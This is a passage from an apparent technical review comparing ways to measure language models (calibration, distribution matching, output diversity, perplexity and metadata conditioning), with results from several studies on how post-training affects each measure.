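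The two measures use mostly different datasets, but this doesn't fully explain the split, because it also appears in the two sources they share. One is a number game, in which people see a few numbers and judge whether another number belongs with them. Given 8 and 16, 11 per cent of people thought that 18 belonged. Instruction tuning improved Llama's accuracy on this game from 62.5 to 67.5 per cent, its log loss from 0.864 to 0.770 and its ECE from 0.024 to 0.017, but its divergence from the human answers rose from 0.060 to 0.094. On the other source, UK residents' opinions on policy questions, the ECE fell from 0.084 to 0.055 and the divergence rose from 0.155 to 0.242.

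Even so, the two measures used slightly different tasks. For the ECE, Llama had to predict one person's next answer after seeing some of that person's earlier ones. For the divergence, it had to predict how a whole group would answer, without seeing any examples. A model that uses examples well but makes poor guesses without them might do well on the first task and badly on the second.

Underconfidence is another possible explanation. Suppose the base model is on average 35 per cent confident in its top answer and right 42 per cent of the time. Sharpening its predictions a little would improve its calibration, but could still move them further from a survey distribution in which opinion is spread over seven options. The published ECE figures don't show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident, so they don't show which explanation is right.

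The flight task has an odd result in the opposite direction. The Spectrum-tuned Llama picked the traveller's flight 33.4 per cent of the time, with a log loss of 1.12. Guessing evenly among three flights gives 33.3 per cent and a log loss of $\ln 3 = 1.10$, so this model had probably learned almost nothing from the traveller's earlier choices. Its base version was right 42.0 per cent of the time, but had a worse log loss (1.45) and a worse ECE (0.070 against 0.046) because it was too confident when it was wrong. Log loss and ECE therefore make the tuned model look like the better predictor, even though it is close to a real case of the label-blind model.

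### Base models and valid answers

The comparison between base and instruction-tuned models depends a good deal on the prompt. Without examples in the prompt, fewer than 20 per cent of the base models' outputs on the 22 naming tasks were valid, compared with more than 70 per cent for the instruction-tuned models. A base model may respond to a request for a US state by continuing some other text in which that request could appear.

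Replacing the task description with three examples reverses the ranking on diversity. With only a description, the base models produced an average of 5.8 distinct valid answers in 100 attempts, and the instruction-tuned models produced 11.7. With only the examples, the base models produced 37.2 and the instruction-tuned models 21.5. Someone who ran only the description test would conclude that instruction tuning increases diversity. The Spectrum-tuned models averaged 36.7 from the description alone, almost as many as the base models produced from examples.

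Raising the sampling temperature broadens a narrow model's output by flattening the distribution before each draw, but this makes wrong answers more likely along with neglected right ones. Sorensen and colleagues tried eight temperatures, from 0.5 to 10. In eight of nine settings, neither of the ordinary versions reached the Spectrum-tuned model's best yield at any temperature.

Validity also complicates distribution matching. When the prompt contained no examples, the base models put only about half of their probability on permitted answers, and the rescaling removes the other half from the score. A base model that matched a survey perfectly within the permitted answers would therefore have a published divergence of zero. If all the invalid text counted as one extra answer, its divergence would be 0.22 nats, close to the instruction-tuned models' average of 0.228.

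Which figure is fairer depends on how the model is used. A researcher who can read the probabilities of the listed answers can rescale them without losing anything, but someone who generates text from the model has to discard half of it and may not always be able to tell which half to discard.

### Small changes in the training recipe

Sorensen and colleagues also varied their own method. These variants help compare the measures because most start from the same base models and use the same data, so any separation between the scores comes from a fairly small change. Log loss here is measured on the multiple-choice tasks and scaled so that the default recipe scores 1.00. Yield is measured on prompts with a description and no examples.

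| Version | Log loss | Divergence | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default Spectrum Tuning | 1.00 | 0.069 | 36.7 |
| Loss on all tokens, not just outputs | 1.01 | 0.075 | 33.0 |
| Bracket-token start | 1.43 | 0.063 | 28.0 |
| Random-token start | 1.44 | 0.079 | 21.0 |
| Smaller batches (256 sequences, not 2,048) | 1.09 | 0.063 | 45.9 |
| Starting from the instruction-tuned model | 1.08 | 0.069 | 33.4 |
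| Base model, no Spectrum Tuning | 1.19 | 0.083 | 5.8 |
| Instruction-tuned model, no Spectrum Tuning | 2.62 | 0.228 | 11.7 |

The training format uses special tokens to mark where each description, input and output begins and ends. Base models have no trained embeddings for these tokens (an embedding is the list of numbers a network uses to represent a token). By default, Spectrum Tuning copies the embeddings from the instruction-tuned model. The measures disagreed most clearly when Sorensen and colleagues instead copied the base model's embeddings for ordinary angle brackets. The divergence was 0.063, as low as in any version, but the log loss was 43 per cent higher than with the default.

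One possible reason is that the log loss includes the marker that closes an output, while the divergence compares only the permitted answers with one another. Uncertainty about when to stop would worsen a model's log loss but not its divergence. If so, the gap reflects formatting more than how well the model predicts people.

Computing the loss on all tokens, not just the outputs, made the measures disagree only slightly. The log loss barely changed, at 1.01, while the divergence rose to 0.075 and the yield fell to 33.0.

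Smaller batches, which allow more updates in one pass, improved the divergence and the yield and raised accuracy by 7 per cent. They also made the log loss 9 per cent worse, so a developer choosing a batch size by log loss alone would have kept the largest one. On the flight task, smaller batches raised the Spectrum-tuned Llama's accuracy from chance level to 40.9 per cent with batches of 512.

Changing the format, without any training, can improve one score and worsen another. When Sorensen and colleagues gave the instruction-tuned models the unfamiliar Spectrum format, the models' average divergence improved from 0.228 to 0.190, but their accuracy on the steerability tasks fell by about 30 per cent.

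After Spectrum Tuning, models that started from the instruction-tuned version matched target distributions as well as those that started from the base, and came close on the other scores. Post-training had therefore either hidden the ability to condition without destroying it, or destroyed it in a way that took little computation to reverse, since each run took between 16 and 30 hours on four graphics processors. Similarly, Dierking and colleagues found that a little training on recognising the opposing view restored much of their models' lost steerability.

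### Limits of the comparison

All the models have between 8 and 14 billion parameters, and Sorensen and colleagues say they have not yet tested larger ones. They do not report correlations between the measures, and correlations across only nine models would not be very informative. The models come in three groups of related models, and most of the variation is between the instruction-tuned versions and the rest, so any two scores that instruction tuning happens to worsen would look strongly correlated.

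The tasks also differ between measures. Calibration uses individual people's choices, usually with examples in the prompt. Distribution matching mostly uses the answers of groups, with no examples. Diversity uses lists of valid answers and has no target distribution. When two of these scores disagree, the cause could be the measure, the task or the prompt.

Even steerability can depend on the answer format. Some models that Dierking and colleagues trained towards one side could no longer choose the opposing option in a multiple-choice question, but could still argue for it in open-ended answers.

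The study does not directly test how well models use metadata, although some of its prompts contain labels. One set of survey questions names a country, as in "Responses from a person from this country: Uruguay", and a set of questions about books gives the respondent's political party. Sorensen and colleagues did not ask the same questions without the labels. The base Gemma's divergence of 0.094 on the country surveys could therefore mean that the model used the country's name well, or only that it made a reasonable guess about how people anywhere answer surveys.

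## Perplexity compared with the use of metadata

Most of the evidence on how models use labels comes from separate work in which researchers attach labels to the pre-training text and compare the resulting models. These studies usually report perplexity too, so they help show whether good perplexity indicates that a model uses labels well.

### Pre-training with web addresses

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, trained models on web pages that began with the address of the site, such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org". They call the method MeCo, short for "metadata conditioning then cooldown", and it has two stages:

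1. For the first 90 per cent of training, every document follows its address. The loss counts only the document's tokens, so training never rewards the model for predicting the address.
2. For the last 10 per cent, the "cooldown", the documents come without addresses.

The cooldown was necessary because a model that saw addresses throughout training averaged only 50.3 on ten benchmark tasks when the prompts had no address, compared with 55.7 for a model trained in the ordinary way. With the cooldown, a model of 1.6 billion parameters did as well after 160 billion tokens as an ordinary model did after 240 billion, so it needed a third less data.

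| Training | Validation perplexity | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 160 billion tokens | 13.2 | 55.7 |
| Ordinary, 240 billion tokens | 12.9 | 56.7 |
| MeCo, 160 billion tokens | 13.3 | 56.7 |

Despite the gain, MeCo has slightly worse perplexity than the ordinary model trained on the same amount of text.

Gao and colleagues then put a web address that suited the task before each prompt, sometimes an invented one such as www.factquizmaster.com. The average score rose by 0.5 points for MeCo and by 0.1 for the ordinary model. The 0.5-point gain is small, given that they trained each model only once. The choice of address mattered more when the prompts contained no worked examples. On common-sense questions, MeCo scored 60.9 per cent with the address of a trivia site and 53.6 per cent with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. Wikipedia's address also made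 both models' free text less toxic, and the effect was larger for MeCo. So two models with almost the same perplexity can differ in how strongly they respond to a label.

None of these tests shows whether the metadata changed the model's output by the right amount. There are no real pages from factquizmaster.com to compare the output with, and Gao and colleagues did not check whether toxicity fell to the level of actual Wikipedia articles.

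To find out what the model gets from an address, the researchers replaced each site's address with a fixed random string, so pages from the same site still began the same way. The average score was again 56.7. Using topics written by another language model gave 56.6, and using only the last part of the address ("org") gave 56.2. The saving in data therefore seems to come from knowing which documents belong together, not from the meaning of the address. The model trained on random strings did just as well on the benchmarks, but it would have had no practice in following "en.wikipedia.org" at the top of a prompt.

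Developers of large models have adopted this kind of training. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open model, describes putting each document's content type, language, domain and source before its text.

### Why a useful label may hardly change the perplexity

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compared three kinds of label on models of 1.5 billion parameters. They used the full web address, a score for educational quality, and a pair of labels for topic and format with 576 possible combinations. Only the address lowered perplexity during training. (They also tried MeCo, but could not reproduce its gains, possibly because their data and evaluation software were different.)

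The result for topics is roughly what we would expect from the amount of information in a topic label. A label with 576 possible values can carry at most $\ln 576 = 6.4$ nats of information about a whole document. Spread over 1,000 tokens, this lowers a perfect predictor's perplexity by at most 0.6 per cent, so a model could use the topic perfectly with little change in its perplexity.

The model trained with topic labels had in fact learned to respond to them. Its average on nine benchmark tasks rose from 46.7 to 47.5 when the prompt included a suitable topic and format. Fan and colleagues also tried exaggerating the label's effect when generating text, by drawing each token from a distribution proportional to

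$$q(x \mid \text{no label}) \left(\frac{q(x \mid \text{label})}{q(x \mid \text{no label})}\right)^{\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma = 1$ this is ordinary conditioning. GPT-4o's average rating of the model's text on health topics was 8.01 out of 10 without a label, 8.26 with ordinary conditioning and 9.07 at $\gamma = 1.5$. On history the ratings were 5.35 without a label, 5.23 with ordinary conditioning and 7.15 at $\gamma = 1.5$. Most of the improvement thus came from exaggerating the label's effect, which improves the model's writing on the topic but makes it worse at predicting what people write about it. The model wrote that Julius Caesar was assassinated because "he wore too much jewelry" when it was given a label for fashion blogs and $\gamma$ was set to 4.

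A large fall in perplexity can also be misleading. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) found that finer-grained quality scores and topics also sped up learning, but found no clear relation between training loss and benchmark performance. Full URLs were the only label that visibly made the loss fall faster, which the researchers attributed to copying. The end of a URL often summarizes the page, so the model can copy words from it. To test whether a model understands what kind of text the *Times* prints, a tester should therefore supply only the site's name.

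### A test with right answers

*MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) tested whether country labels change a model's predictions correctly. It used 1,700 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as "When does the school year start?", which has different answers in the United States and Australia. Each question was paired with two countries and their correct answers, and the test checked whether the model's preference moved towards the right answer under both country labels. A model that always gives the American answer would fail this test, even though it would do well on American questions.

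They trained models from scratch on the same news articles, with or without the address, country and continent at the top. When the test prompts included these labels, the results were as follows:

| Model size | Trained without labels | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.0% of pairs switched | 7.8% |
| 3 billion parameters | 21.4% | 24.1% |

Perplexity improved along with switching. Models that had labels in both training and testing had the lowest perplexity on held-out news from their own continent, measured only on the words of the articles. The larger models switched far more often, with or without labelled training, and larger models generally also have lower perplexity. Perplexity is therefore likely to be a fair guide to the use of labels when comparing a weak model with a much stronger one. It is a poor guide to how often a model uses them, since even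 the best of these models failed to switch on three quarters of the pairs.

### Equal loss with unequal inference

With real text, it is hard to know how much a model should be able to infer about the source. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa et al., 2025) avoids this problem by using text generated from artificial grammars. Each grammar starts with a single symbol and replaces every symbol with two or three others, for five rounds. Each round uses one of two possible sets of rules, and a binary label records which one, so the five labels together identify one of $2^5 = 32$ grammars.

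They trained four models, which received the first 0, 1, 3 or 5 labels. Half of the training strings came with these labels, and the other half came with blanks in their place. The loss covered only the string, so the models differed only in how much information they received about its source.

All four models had practically the same loss when tested without labels, but the models trained on labels had a much lower loss when labels were present. Higuchi and colleagues then ran two more tests without labels to look for a difference that the average loss might have missed.

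The first was a probe, a simple classifier used to predict the labels from the network's internal activations. After five tokens of text, the probe did about as well as chance on the models trained with three or five labels, and clearly better on the model trained with none. By 50 to 100 tokens, the gap had mostly disappeared.

For the second, they gave each model the start of a string and checked whether its continuation was grammatical. These are the shares of grammatical strings, alongside the test loss:

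| Labels shown in training | Loss at token 25 | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7471 | 0.810 | 0.834 | 0.816 | 0.834 |
| 1 | 0.7474 | 0.802 | 0.820 | 0.884 | 0.860 |
| 3 | 0.7472 | 0.072 | 0.884 | 0.878 | 0.856 |
| 5 | 0.7476 | 0.000 | 0.740 | 0.830 | 0.824 |

With a five-token prompt, the models trained with three or five labels almost never produced a grammatical string. With 25 tokens, the three-label model did better than the model trained without labels, scoring 0.878 compared with 0.816.

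An appendix to the paper reports calibration on the same unlabelled test text. Expected calibration error fell during training in every model and did not differ significantly between models trained with and without labels. Perplexity and calibration agreed here, and neither showed what the other two tests found.

Higuchi and colleagues explain the results by splitting prediction into the same two steps that an ambiguous news header requires, inferring the source and then predicting the text given that source. A model that gets the label in half of its training is trained less on inferring the source but learns more easily to predict text from it. In the mix of Wikipedia and Reddit that Castillo and colleagues describe, a few Reddit-like sentences could change the inferred source and push the whole continuation into a "Reddit mode", but a model given the source as an input doesn't have to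 infer it.

This complicates the measurement of label use. In the example of the two newspapers, naming the paper lowers the loss by only 0.146 nats for a model that uses the clues in an editorial's opening lines, but by 0.368 nats for a model that does not. The model that is worse at recognising sources therefore scores higher on metadata sensitivity.

The losses at individual positions count against Higuchi and colleagues' suggestion that the average loss stays the same because the label-trained models' weaker inference and better prediction cancel out. If so, these models should have a higher loss near the start of a string, where there is little to infer the source from, and a lower loss later on. But the losses differ by no more than 0.0005 at any of the five reported positions, from the first token to the fifty-first.

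The collapse on short prompts is also so large that it is hard to reconcile with equal losses. All real strings are grammatical, so a model whose continuations are grammatical 7.2 per cent of the time assigns at most 7.2 per cent of its probability to real continuations. Its total loss on them must be at least $-\ln 0.072 = 2.6$ nats above the minimum. Even spread over the longest possible string, 243 tokens, that is 0.011 nats per token, about 20 times the largest gap in the reported losses. The model trained without labels could have an equally high loss for some other reason, but the totals would be unlikely to match at every position by coincidence.

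It seems more likely that the two tests used different text. Each training string follows one set of rules at each level, but according to the paper, the prompts for the grammatical test came from a pooled grammar that allows either set at any point. If so, the label-trained models failed on slightly unfamiliar strings that the test loss did not cover. The study would still show that models with the same perplexity can behave very differently, but the choice of test text would explain the difference as much as the labels would.

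Results on real text give some support to the idea that prompt length matters. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, the model trained with addresses beat the ordinary one by 47.8 to 46.7 when the prompt contained five worked examples, but only by 46.9 to 46.7 when it contained none. *Beyond URLs* reports that probes for author, topic and quality all did worst on the ordinary model after up to 100 tokens of a document. These results fit the advantage Higuchi and colleagues found with longer prompts, but neither study shows a collapse with short ones.

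### The choice of text for perplexity

Perplexity depends on the text a tester picks, and this matters most after post-training, when the pre-training text and the post-training data are both obvious choices. Suppose the stories in the pre-training text take place in 100 equally common settings, and the stories in the post-training data use only 10 of these. A model that spreads its stories evenly over all 100 settings loses $\ln 100 = 4.6$ nats on the choice of setting, whichever text the tester uses. A model that spreads its stories evenly over only the 10 loses $\ln 10 = 2.3$ nats on the post-training data, so it looks better there. It does much worse on the pre-training text, because it gives almost no probability to nine tenths of the stories.

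Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, found this pattern in practice. They varied the size of the model, the amount of post-training data and the training settings, and measured how well each model predicted held-out post-training examples. Models that predicted these examples better wrote less varied stories, as did models trained on more post-training examples. To measure variety, they had another language model describe each story in one word on each of eight points, such as its location, its genre and the name of its main character, and averaged the entropy of these descriptions.

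Their explanation separates what a response is about from how the model words it. With $x$ as the prompt, $y$ as the response and $z$ as its meaning (topic, setting, characters and so on), post-training data follow a distribution

$$P^*(y \mid x) = \int R^*(z \mid x)\, Q^*(y \mid x, z)\, dz.$$

$R^*$ is the choice of meanings and $Q^*$ is the wording of a response once its meaning is fixed. Developers want the model to learn $Q^*$, since this is where helpfulness and good form come from. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches $R^*$ as well, and if the post-training data cover few meanings, the model learns to produce few. Springer and colleagues would rather keep the pre-training distribution of meanings, $R$, and combine it with the new wording:

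$$P^*_R(y \mid x) = \int R(z \mid x)\, Q^*(y \mid x, z)\, dz.$$

Their method, annotation-anchored training, makes $z$ visible as text:

1. Before pre-training, a language model tags each passage of the corpus with short labels, such as "topic: family relationships" or "location: Baghdad". The new model trains on the tags and passages in alternation, so it learns which tags are likely to come next.
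2. In post-training, each example consists of a prompt, tags for the response and the response. The loss leaves out the tags, apart from the names of the tag types in 0.3 per cent of examples, which keep the format stable. The model thus learns how to word a response with given tags, without direct training on which tags to choose.
3. When someone uses the model, it first generates tags and then a response that follows them. The user sees only the response.

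The entropy of the stories changed as follows:

| Model | 0.6 billion parameters | 1 billion | 2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| Annotation-anchored | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| Annotation-anchored, no tags at generation | 6.26 | 6.48 | 7.01 |

In the largest model, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the entropy by 1.68 and the anchored method lowered it by 0.26, about a sixth as much. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered it 3.7 times as much as the anchored method in the smallest model and 2.3 times as much in the middle one. At every size, the two methods' average scores on nine reasoning and knowledge benchmarks were within about a point and a half of each other.

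In the last row of the table, the model wrote varied stories when it generated tags first and a narrow range of stories when it did not, with the same weights in both cases. The range of meanings had survived post-training, but the model could produce it only by generating tags first.

In a further experiment, Springer and colleagues changed only the variety of the fine-tuning data, using sets of about 200,000 short stories limited to 5, 14 or 48 topics. With ordinary fine-tuning, models trained on more varied data wrote more varied stories. This effect was much smaller in the anchored models.

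Anchoring also reversed the correlation between perplexity and diversity, so the models that predicted the post-training examples better now wrote more varied stories. The correlation can therefore change sign with the training method, even when the post-training data stay the same.

### Before and after post-training

Few studies directly test how post-training changes a model's use of labels. Gao and colleagues say they did not study how labelled pre-training interacts with post-training.

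The nearest test concerns dates. Herel, Mikolov and colleagues (2024), in *Time Awareness in Large Language Models*, collected more than 8,000 news events from 2018 to 2024. They wrote each one after a series of different dates, in the form "It is 16 September, 2023" followed by the event, and took the date that gave the whole text the highest probability as the model's answer. Guessing the year would be right about one time in seven. The base version of Gemma-2 27B was right 55.2 per cent of the time and the instruction-tuned version 44.1 per cent. The smaller Gemma-2 models fell by between five and six points, and Qwen-2.5 72B by about two. (For Llama-3.1 8B the paper gives two different pairs of figures, though the tuned version is worse in both.)

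These falls are suggestive, but they could have causes other than a weaker response to dates. The score is the sum of two parts,

$$\log q(\text{date}) + \log q(\text{event} \mid \text{date}),$$

and only the second reflects what the date does to the prediction. Suppose post-training makes a model think a text is ten times as likely to open with a date in 2023 as with one in 2019. It will then pick 2023 for an event that it considers five times as likely in 2019, even though it responds to the date correctly.

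The tuned models may also have lost some of the facts, and a model that has lost the facts about an event can't place it in the right year, however well it uses dates. Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, entered a competition in which a model has to list every correct answer to a factual query from memory. Their base model scored 0.684 and its instruction-tuned version scored 0.568. They attribute the difference to the models' weights rather than the prompts.

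*Represented but misread* (2026), another recent study relevant to the inference of sources, tested models' judgements about who wrote a text. It used $d'$, which is zero for a model that cannot tell the cases apart. Post-training lowered $d'$ by 0.45 to 0.95 in the three comparisons where the model gave varied answers to the same plain prompt both before and after post-training. But $d'$ fell under all three wordings of the question in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and text type.

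A cleaner test would take fresh articles with verified dates and sources, and compute the loss of a base model and its post-trained version on each article with the right label, with no label and with a wrong one. On the answers in the two-newspaper example, an ideal predictor's loss would be 0.325 nats with the right label, 0.693 with no label and 2.08 with a wrong one, while a model that ignored the label would have a loss of 0.693 each time. Perplexity is the right measure to use in such a test, provided that the tester controls the label and the text. A single perplexity on ordinary unlabelled text indicates only how well the model predicts more text of that kind, and cannot show that its predictions would change if someone changed the date.

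## Diversity compared with calibration and with distribution matching

Sharpening always makes a model's answers less diverse, but it can either improve or damage calibration. In the example of the two newspapers, suppose an underconfident model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 for paper A and 0.3 for paper B, when the true frequencies are 0.9 and 0.1. Its ECE is 0.2 and its output entropy is 0.611 nats. Sharpening its answers to 0.9 and 0.1 lowers the ECE to zero and the entropy to 0.325 nats. Sharpening them further, to 0.99 and 0.01, lowers the entropy to 0.056 nats but raises the ECE to 0.09. A tester therefore can't tell from a loss of diversity whether calibration improved without also knowing whether the model started out underconfident or overconfident.

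Studies of real models have found mixed results too, partly because "calibration" and "diversity" each cover several measures that can disagree among themselves.

### Two versions of each measure

Proskurina and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on three sets of multiple-choice questions: ARC-Easy (school science), MMLU (academic and professional subjects) and CommonsenseQA. They computed one ECE from the probability that the model gave to its chosen answer, relative to the other options. They computed another from stated confidence, by asking the model in a second prompt how likely that answer was to be correct. These are the results in per cent, with the base model first:

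| Model and questions | ECE of answer probabilities | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, ARC-Easy | 6.9 → 11.3 | 35.3 → 22.8 |
| Qwen, MMLU | 4.4 → 21.3 | 40.8 → 29.8 |
| Qwen, CommonsenseQA | 1.6 → 12.7 | 59.1 → 47.0 |
| Mistral, ARC-Easy | 8.4 → 10.2 | 10.8 → 11.9 |
| Mistral, MMLU | 1.2 → 22.3 | 36.6 → 35.4 |
| Mistral, CommonsenseQA | 5.1 → 15.2 | 24.9 → 27.6 |
| Llama, ARC-Easy | 8.0 → 8.5 | 33.0 → 8.5 |
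| Llama, MMLU | 0.5 → 5.9 | 16.6 → 23.7 |
| Llama, CommonsenseQA | 7.7 → 11.5 | 24.0 → 15.9 |

Instruction tuning worsened the calibration of answer probabilities in all nine cases, but improved the calibration of stated confidence in six.

The averages for Llama suggest why stated confidence sometimes improved. Across all three question sets, the base model's average stated confidence was between 47 and 49 per cent, well below its accuracy, while the tuned model's was between 90 and 92 per cent, well above its accuracy. On ARC-Easy both versions were right 82 per cent of the time, which is much closer to 90 than to 49, so the ECE fell. On MMLU the tuned model was right only 68 per cent of the time, and the ECE rose. In every case Llama's ECE is within a percentage point of the difference between average confidence and accuracy. The good result on ARC-Easy therefore seems to reflect how easy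 the questions were, and is little evidence that the tuned model's stated confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones.

To measure diversity, Proskurina and colleagues had each model explain its answer to every question five times. They computed how much each explanation overlapped with the other four (Self-BLEU) and what share of the word pairs were distinct. The explanations overlapped more in all nine cases. The share of distinct word pairs fell in six cases and rose in three, including Mistral on CommonsenseQA, where it went from 0.719 to 0.750. Both measures can rise together because a model can repeat itself less within each explanation while following the same outline every time.

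A tuned model might also write more similar explanations because it chooses different answers or writes at a different length. To check this, the researchers kept only the CommonsenseQA questions on which the model chose the same answer before and after tuning, and cut the explanations to matching lengths. The explanations were still more alike after tuning, but the change was smaller. On a scale where 1 means no overlap, Llama's score fell by 0.012 with these controls and by 0.041 without them. Mistral's score fell by 0.069 with them and by 0.088 without them.

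In this study, whether diversity and calibration agree depends on how each is measured. The overlap between explanations and the ECE of answer probabilities both got worse in all nine cases. The share of distinct word pairs and the ECE of stated confidence moved in the same direction, both better or both worse, in only four of the nine. Even the first pair agreed only on the direction of change. Mistral's explanations lost about as much variety on ARC-Easy as on MMLU, but its ECE rose by 1.8 points on ARC-Easy and 21.1 on MMLU.

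### Stated and internal confidence

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of confidence more widely, using 30 models and eight tasks with fixed answer options. Each model rated its confidence in its own answer from 0 to 10. Across individual questions, the average correlation between this rating and the probability the model assigned to that answer was only 0.135.

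Averaging both kinds of confidence over each combination of task, model and prompt instead gave a correlation of 0.48. Much of this came from instruction-tuned models tending to have higher confidence of both kinds than base models. Among the tuned models the correlation was practically zero, and among the base models it was 0.26. The tuned models' answer probabilities were often near 1 and their ratings near the top of the scale, which left little variation to correlate.

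Zhang and colleagues' result for stated confidence is the opposite of what Proskurina and colleagues mostly found. The average ECE was 0.191 for base models and 0.287 for instruction-tuned ones. The difference probably comes from how confident the base models were to begin with. Zhang and colleagues gave them two worked examples that included confidence ratings, and the smaller ones then mostly rated their confidence 8 or 10. These models had no large underconfidence for instruction tuning to correct, unlike the base Llama, whose confidence averaged under 50 per cent.

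Stated confidence is easy to shift. Adding criticism, approval or an irrelevant remark to the prompt raised the models' stated confidence and weakened its correlation with the answer probabilities. Asking a model to base its rating on its internal probabilities did not significantly help.

Badly calibrated ratings can still be useful for ranking. In a small test with GPT-4.1 nano, Zhang and colleagues drew 16 answers to each question. A simple majority vote was right 73.1 per cent of the time. Weighting the votes by the model's ratings raised this to 78.3 per cent, because the ratings varied. In the main experiment, more diverse ratings correlated better with the answer probabilities but were further from them in absolute terms.

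### When repeated answers are all the same

If an interface returns only text, a tester can use diversity to measure a model's confidence, by asking the same question many times and treating agreement as certainty. A common version of this method, semantic entropy, groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. When all the answers fall into one group, the entropy is zero whether the answer is right or wrong, so the method cannot work.

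Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, measured how often this happens by drawing ten answers from the instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B to each of the 790 questions in TruthfulQA, a test built largely around popular misconceptions. When answers were grouped by the pairs of characters they shared, all ten fell into one group on 40 per cent of the questions. This rose to 79 per cent with embeddings, which compare meaning more than wording. On 322 questions, the model varied its wording but gave what the embeddings classed as the same answer.

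Liu then tested whether each uncertainty score was higher for wrong answers than for right ones, using AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the questions whose sampled answers all fell into one group when grouped by shared characters, semantic entropy scored exactly 0.5, because it gives all those questions the same score. The average entropy of the model's token probabilities scored 0.603, so the probabilities still held a little information about likely errors that the sampled answers did not.

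Liu's figures also limit how well calibrated agreement can be. Another language model judged 54.6 per cent of the answers correct. If the answers to 79 per cent of the questions all had the same meaning, the model must have given the same wrong answer every time on at least 24 per cent of all questions. Anyone who treated unanimous answers as certain would be wrong on at least 31 per cent of the questions with unanimous answers.

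The base version of the same model had the opposite problem, averaging 9.26 groups out of ten on the first 200 questions, compared with 3.58 for the tuned version. When nearly every answer differs from the others, the amount of disagreement varies little from question to question and is also a poor guide to which answers are wrong.

How far tuning narrowed the answers depended on the model. The tuned Qwen3-14B's answers all fell into a single group on 28.5 per cent of those 200 questions, and the tuned Mistral-7B's on only 1 per cent. Liu also followed two models through the stages of post-training and concluded that preference training, not instruction tuning, causes the collapse. In the Zephyr model, the share of questions with a single group rose from 0 to 1.5 per cent after instruction tuning and to 4 per cent after preference training. But the average number of groups fell by almost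 the same amount at each stage, from 9.28 to 8.63 and then to 8.01, so his conclusion applies more to complete collapse than to the loss of diversity in general. In the other model, Tulu 3, the number of groups fell slightly at the first stage and rose again at the second.

The percentages also depend on the method. On the same 200 questions, comparing answers by shared characters gave 28.5 per cent, while models that test whether two answers imply each other gave between 6 and 9 per cent. In a smaller test on 50 questions, the figure fell from 32 to 8 per cent when Liu raised the limit on answer length from 40 to 200 tokens. He also reports that answers form a single group more often at higher similarity thresholds, although a stricter threshold should split them into more groups. The difference between the base and tuned versions of Qwen, which he measured in the same way, is more reliable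 than any of these figures.

### Random numbers

Diversity and distribution matching have a closer mathematical link than diversity and calibration. If the correct distribution $u$ is uniform over $k$ answers, then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, u) = \ln k - H(q),$$

so the more diverse model is by definition the better match. Tests with a uniform target cannot show whether the two properties would separate elsewhere, but they do show how much post-training affects both.

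West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked versions of Llama 3.1 for a random whole number from 0 to 10. They tested the base model, Meta's instruction-tuned version and three versions from the open Tulu 3 recipe, each at 8 and 70 billion parameters. The base models' answers were fairly close to uniform. The post-trained models were strongly biased toward 7, and Meta's version gave it most of the time. The base models' most frequent answer was also 7, but by a much smaller margin, so post-training seems to have exaggerated an existing bias.

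*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) read the models' probabilities directly, which avoids sampling noise. With 30 numbers to choose from, all 15 instruction-tuned models were further from uniform than their base versions. The base OLMo-2-7B gave its most likely number a probability of 4.5 per cent, compared with 3.3 per cent under a uniform distribution. In another pair, the base model's most likely number was 17, at 17.8 per cent, while the tuned version gave 99.3 per cent to 15.

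West and Potts also asked models for ten random numbers at once, and on this task the results for matching and diversity diverged. The $\chi^2$ scores below measure how far the overall frequencies of the numbers were from equal, so a lower score means better matching.

| Version of Llama 3.1 | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 13.9 | 29.2 |
| Meta's instruction-tuned version | 115.1 | 43.6 |
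| Tulu, instruction tuning only | 52.3 | 21.8 |
| Tulu, with preference training | 100.8 | 22.9 |
| Tulu, full recipe | 129.1 | 18.3 |

At 70 billion parameters, all three Tulu models matched the equal frequencies better than the base model by avoiding repeats. The most common number of repeats in a sequence was zero for every post-trained model, and three for the base models and for a true random generator. Ten independent draws from eleven numbers contain no repeats in only about one of every 650 sequences. Avoiding repeats evens out how often each number appears, but it makes each number depend on the ones before it.

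The overall frequencies don't show errors in the probability of the next number given the previous ones, just as the perfect match in the two newspapers' pooled answers didn't show the large errors for each paper. A tester who looked only at the frequencies would rank the full Tulu recipe above the base model at generating random sequences, though it is clearly worse.

The same narrowing makes tuned models do worse in games that reward unpredictability. West and Potts had the models play rock paper scissors against a program that could see their probabilities and always chose the move most likely to win the round. A random player would win as often as it lost. The 70-billion-parameter base model's loss rate was 15 percentage points higher than its win rate, and for Meta's tuned version the gap was 50 points. In a hiding game, where random play would have a win rate 71 points higher than its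 loss rate, the base model's win rate was 51 points higher, while that of Meta's version was 38 points lower. The tuned models became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss.

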